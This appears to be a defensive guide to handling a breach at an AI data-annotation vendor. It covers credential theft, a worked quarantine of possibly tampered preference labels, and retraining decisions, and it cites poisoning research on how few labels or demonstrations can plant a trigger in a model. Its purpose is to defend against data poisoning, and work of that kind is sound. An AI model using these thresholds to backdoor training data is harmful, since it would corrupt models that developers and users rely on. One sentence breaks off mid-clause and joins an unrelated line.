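A vendor can limit the damage from stolen credentials by giving each customer's project its own storage and passwords. This separation has to withstand malware that searches across projects. On computers managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running many programs together, the LiteLLM malware tried to read the secrets in every namespace, the division that keeps one project apart from others. The separation also doesn't help if one administrator's password opens every project.

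Short-lived credentials make theft less useful. If a database password expires after an hour, a thief can't use it the next day. PyPI recommends short-lived credentials for publishing software, and LiteLLM has begun adopting them. But the malware also tried to install a backdoor, and an intruder whose backdoor is still in place can steal the next password.

Vendors can also wait before installing newly released software. PyPI suggests a delay of, for example, three days, which would have been long enough to avoid a package that it quarantined within about three hours. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the malware in that time, and the vendor needs a way to install urgent security fixes sooner. LiteLLM's own packaged version, which pinned its components to specific versions, was unaffected. The AI supply chain guidance led by Australia's cybersecurity agency is relevant here because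 Mercor's weak point was a piece of software, not its data or workers.

The developer can compare each delivered file with the vendor's originals to catch changes made during export or transfer, including honest mistakes. The comparison doesn't catch changes that an intruder made in the database before the export, because the altered original and the delivered file will match. It is much more useful if the developer received its own copy, or at least a fingerprint, when the annotator submitted the work.

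### A worked response

Suppose a vendor's 1,000 annotators each judge 50 comparisons a week, and the vendor sends them to the developer in weekly batches of 50,000. After 20 batches, or a million comparisons, the vendor reports that an intruder was in its systems throughout week 19. The intruder had the database password and the logins of 40 annotators.

The developer should first stop accepting data from the vendor and block the vendor's access to the developer's systems. It should also pause any training run that is about to use the recent batches. Nobody should delete anything yet, because the altered records and the logs are evidence. The developer can start accepting data again once the vendor has replaced every credential on the affected computers and outside investigators have confirmed that no backdoor remains.

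Stopping intake is expensive, and Meta and OpenAI made different decisions about whether to stop taking data from Mercor. If annotators work entirely in the developer's own software, an intruder at the vendor has less to alter, and the developer may reasonably continue intake while it investigates. The developer should stop intake if the vendor holds the only original copies.

Next, the developer has to work out when the data was exposed. The exposure begins at the earliest moment the intruder could have entered and ends when the last stolen credential stopped working, which may be days after the vendor first noticed a problem. The developer should check older labels as well as those entered during that period, because an intruder with write access can edit existing records.

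In this example, the developer had already received batches 1 to 17 before week 19, so its copies of them are safe from the intruder. Batch 18 was finished but still at the vendor, and annotators were working on batch 19. The vendor replaced all the passwords before work began on batch 20, so only batches 18 and 19 are suspect. The developer's records determine how much of those two batches it has to quarantine. The table is based on the assumptions that any signatures were made in the developer's own system when annotators submitted their work, and that replacing a label takes one minute of work paid at $15 an hour.

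| Records available | What goes into quarantine | Comparisons | Share of all data | Wages to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, signature and annotator | Labels from the 40 stolen logins in batch 19 | 2,000 | 0.2% | $500 |
| Batch and signature | All of batch 19 | 50,000 | 5% | $12,500 |
| Batch only | Batches 18 and 19 | 100,000 | 10% | $25,000 |
| None, because the developer shuffled the batches together | Everything | 1,000,000 | 100% | $250,000 |

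Signatures let the developer confirm that nobody edited batch 18 after the annotators submitted it, and find any direct edits to batch 19. They can't show whether the labels submitted through the 40 stolen logins are legitimate, because those labels also have valid signatures. The developer therefore needs to know which annotator's login each label came from. Without that information, it has to treat 50,000 labels as suspect instead of 2,000.

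A developer with poor records also has to allow for more false labels in the worst case. If all 2,000 labels in the smallest quarantine were false, they would be 0.2% of the data, less than half the share that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Even if the 40 annotators were the project's drug specialists and had judged only drug interactions, the false labels would be about 5% of the 40,000 labels on that subject. The model would then give the cautious answer to vendor A's drug question 94% of the time instead of 98%. But a developer that knows only which batch was affected has to consider that 10% of its data might be false, twice the share that changed Rando and Tramèr's main model.

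A vendor can supply the annotator and date for each item, but only the developer knows which batches went into which model, and that record is often the one missing. An assessor can check for this gap before any breach by picking 20 items from the training data and asking the developer to name, for each one, the annotator, the batch, the version of the guidelines and every model trained on it.

### Auditing the quarantine and deciding whether to retrain

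The developer can throw away all 2,000 quarantined labels and buy new ones for $500 instead of working out which are false. It should still have auditors judge some of the old labels again, because confirmed flips would show that the intruder meant to alter data and not just steal it. The developer would then have reason to look harder at batch 20 and at anything else the vendor handles.

A developer can also discard 100,000 labels and continue, but discarding a million could stop the project. A developer that can't discard the labels has to rely on sampling and on searching the data and the trained model, and these methods can easily miss a rare trigger.

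If no model has trained on the quarantined data, the developer can simply leave it out. Otherwise, the decision depends on what kind of data it is:

- **Preference labels:** A developer with a separate reward model can retrain that model without the suspect labels and compare the scores. If they barely differ and the worst case is 0.2%, it could reasonably keep the main model. The scores should include prompts with phrases that are unusually common in the quarantined data.
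- **Demonstrations:** The case for retraining is much stronger. If the 40 stolen logins had belonged to writers who each submitted five demonstrations that week, the quarantine would hold 200, more than twice the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- **Guidelines and rubrics:** The developer has to quarantine everything that annotators judged, or a grader scored, under the altered version, including work from after the intruder left.

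To retrain, the developer can return to the last version of the model saved before the suspect data was added, which takes much less computation than starting again. Training the affected model for a few more rounds on clean data is not a reliable substitute. If the affected model has already been released, the developer may also have to put the previous release back into service while it retrains.

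The developer will usually have to decide what to quarantine before it has all the facts. Mercor took 87 days after the intrusion ended to tell affected contractors which of their data the intruder had taken, though it says it was in regular contact with customers throughout. A developer could train and release a model in that time. It makes sense to first quarantine all the data that could plausibly be affected, then release data from quarantine as the vendor's findings arrive.

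### Telling other customers

An intruder who reaches one customer's project may have reached others. Mercor says it gave each customer findings specific to that customer. This protects customers' secrets but can hide a pattern that spans several customers. If the same odd phrase appears 30 times in each of three developers' data, each developer may dismiss it as chance, although the three cases together would be strong evidence of tampering.

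The vendor can tell every customer the dates of the intrusion, the kinds of credentials stolen and the affected annotators' account numbers without revealing anyone's prompts. It should share these details as soon as it knows them, even if it can't yet tell whether data changed. A confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract could prevent developers from warning one another, so each developer should negotiate an exception for suspected tampering before it sends the vendor any work.
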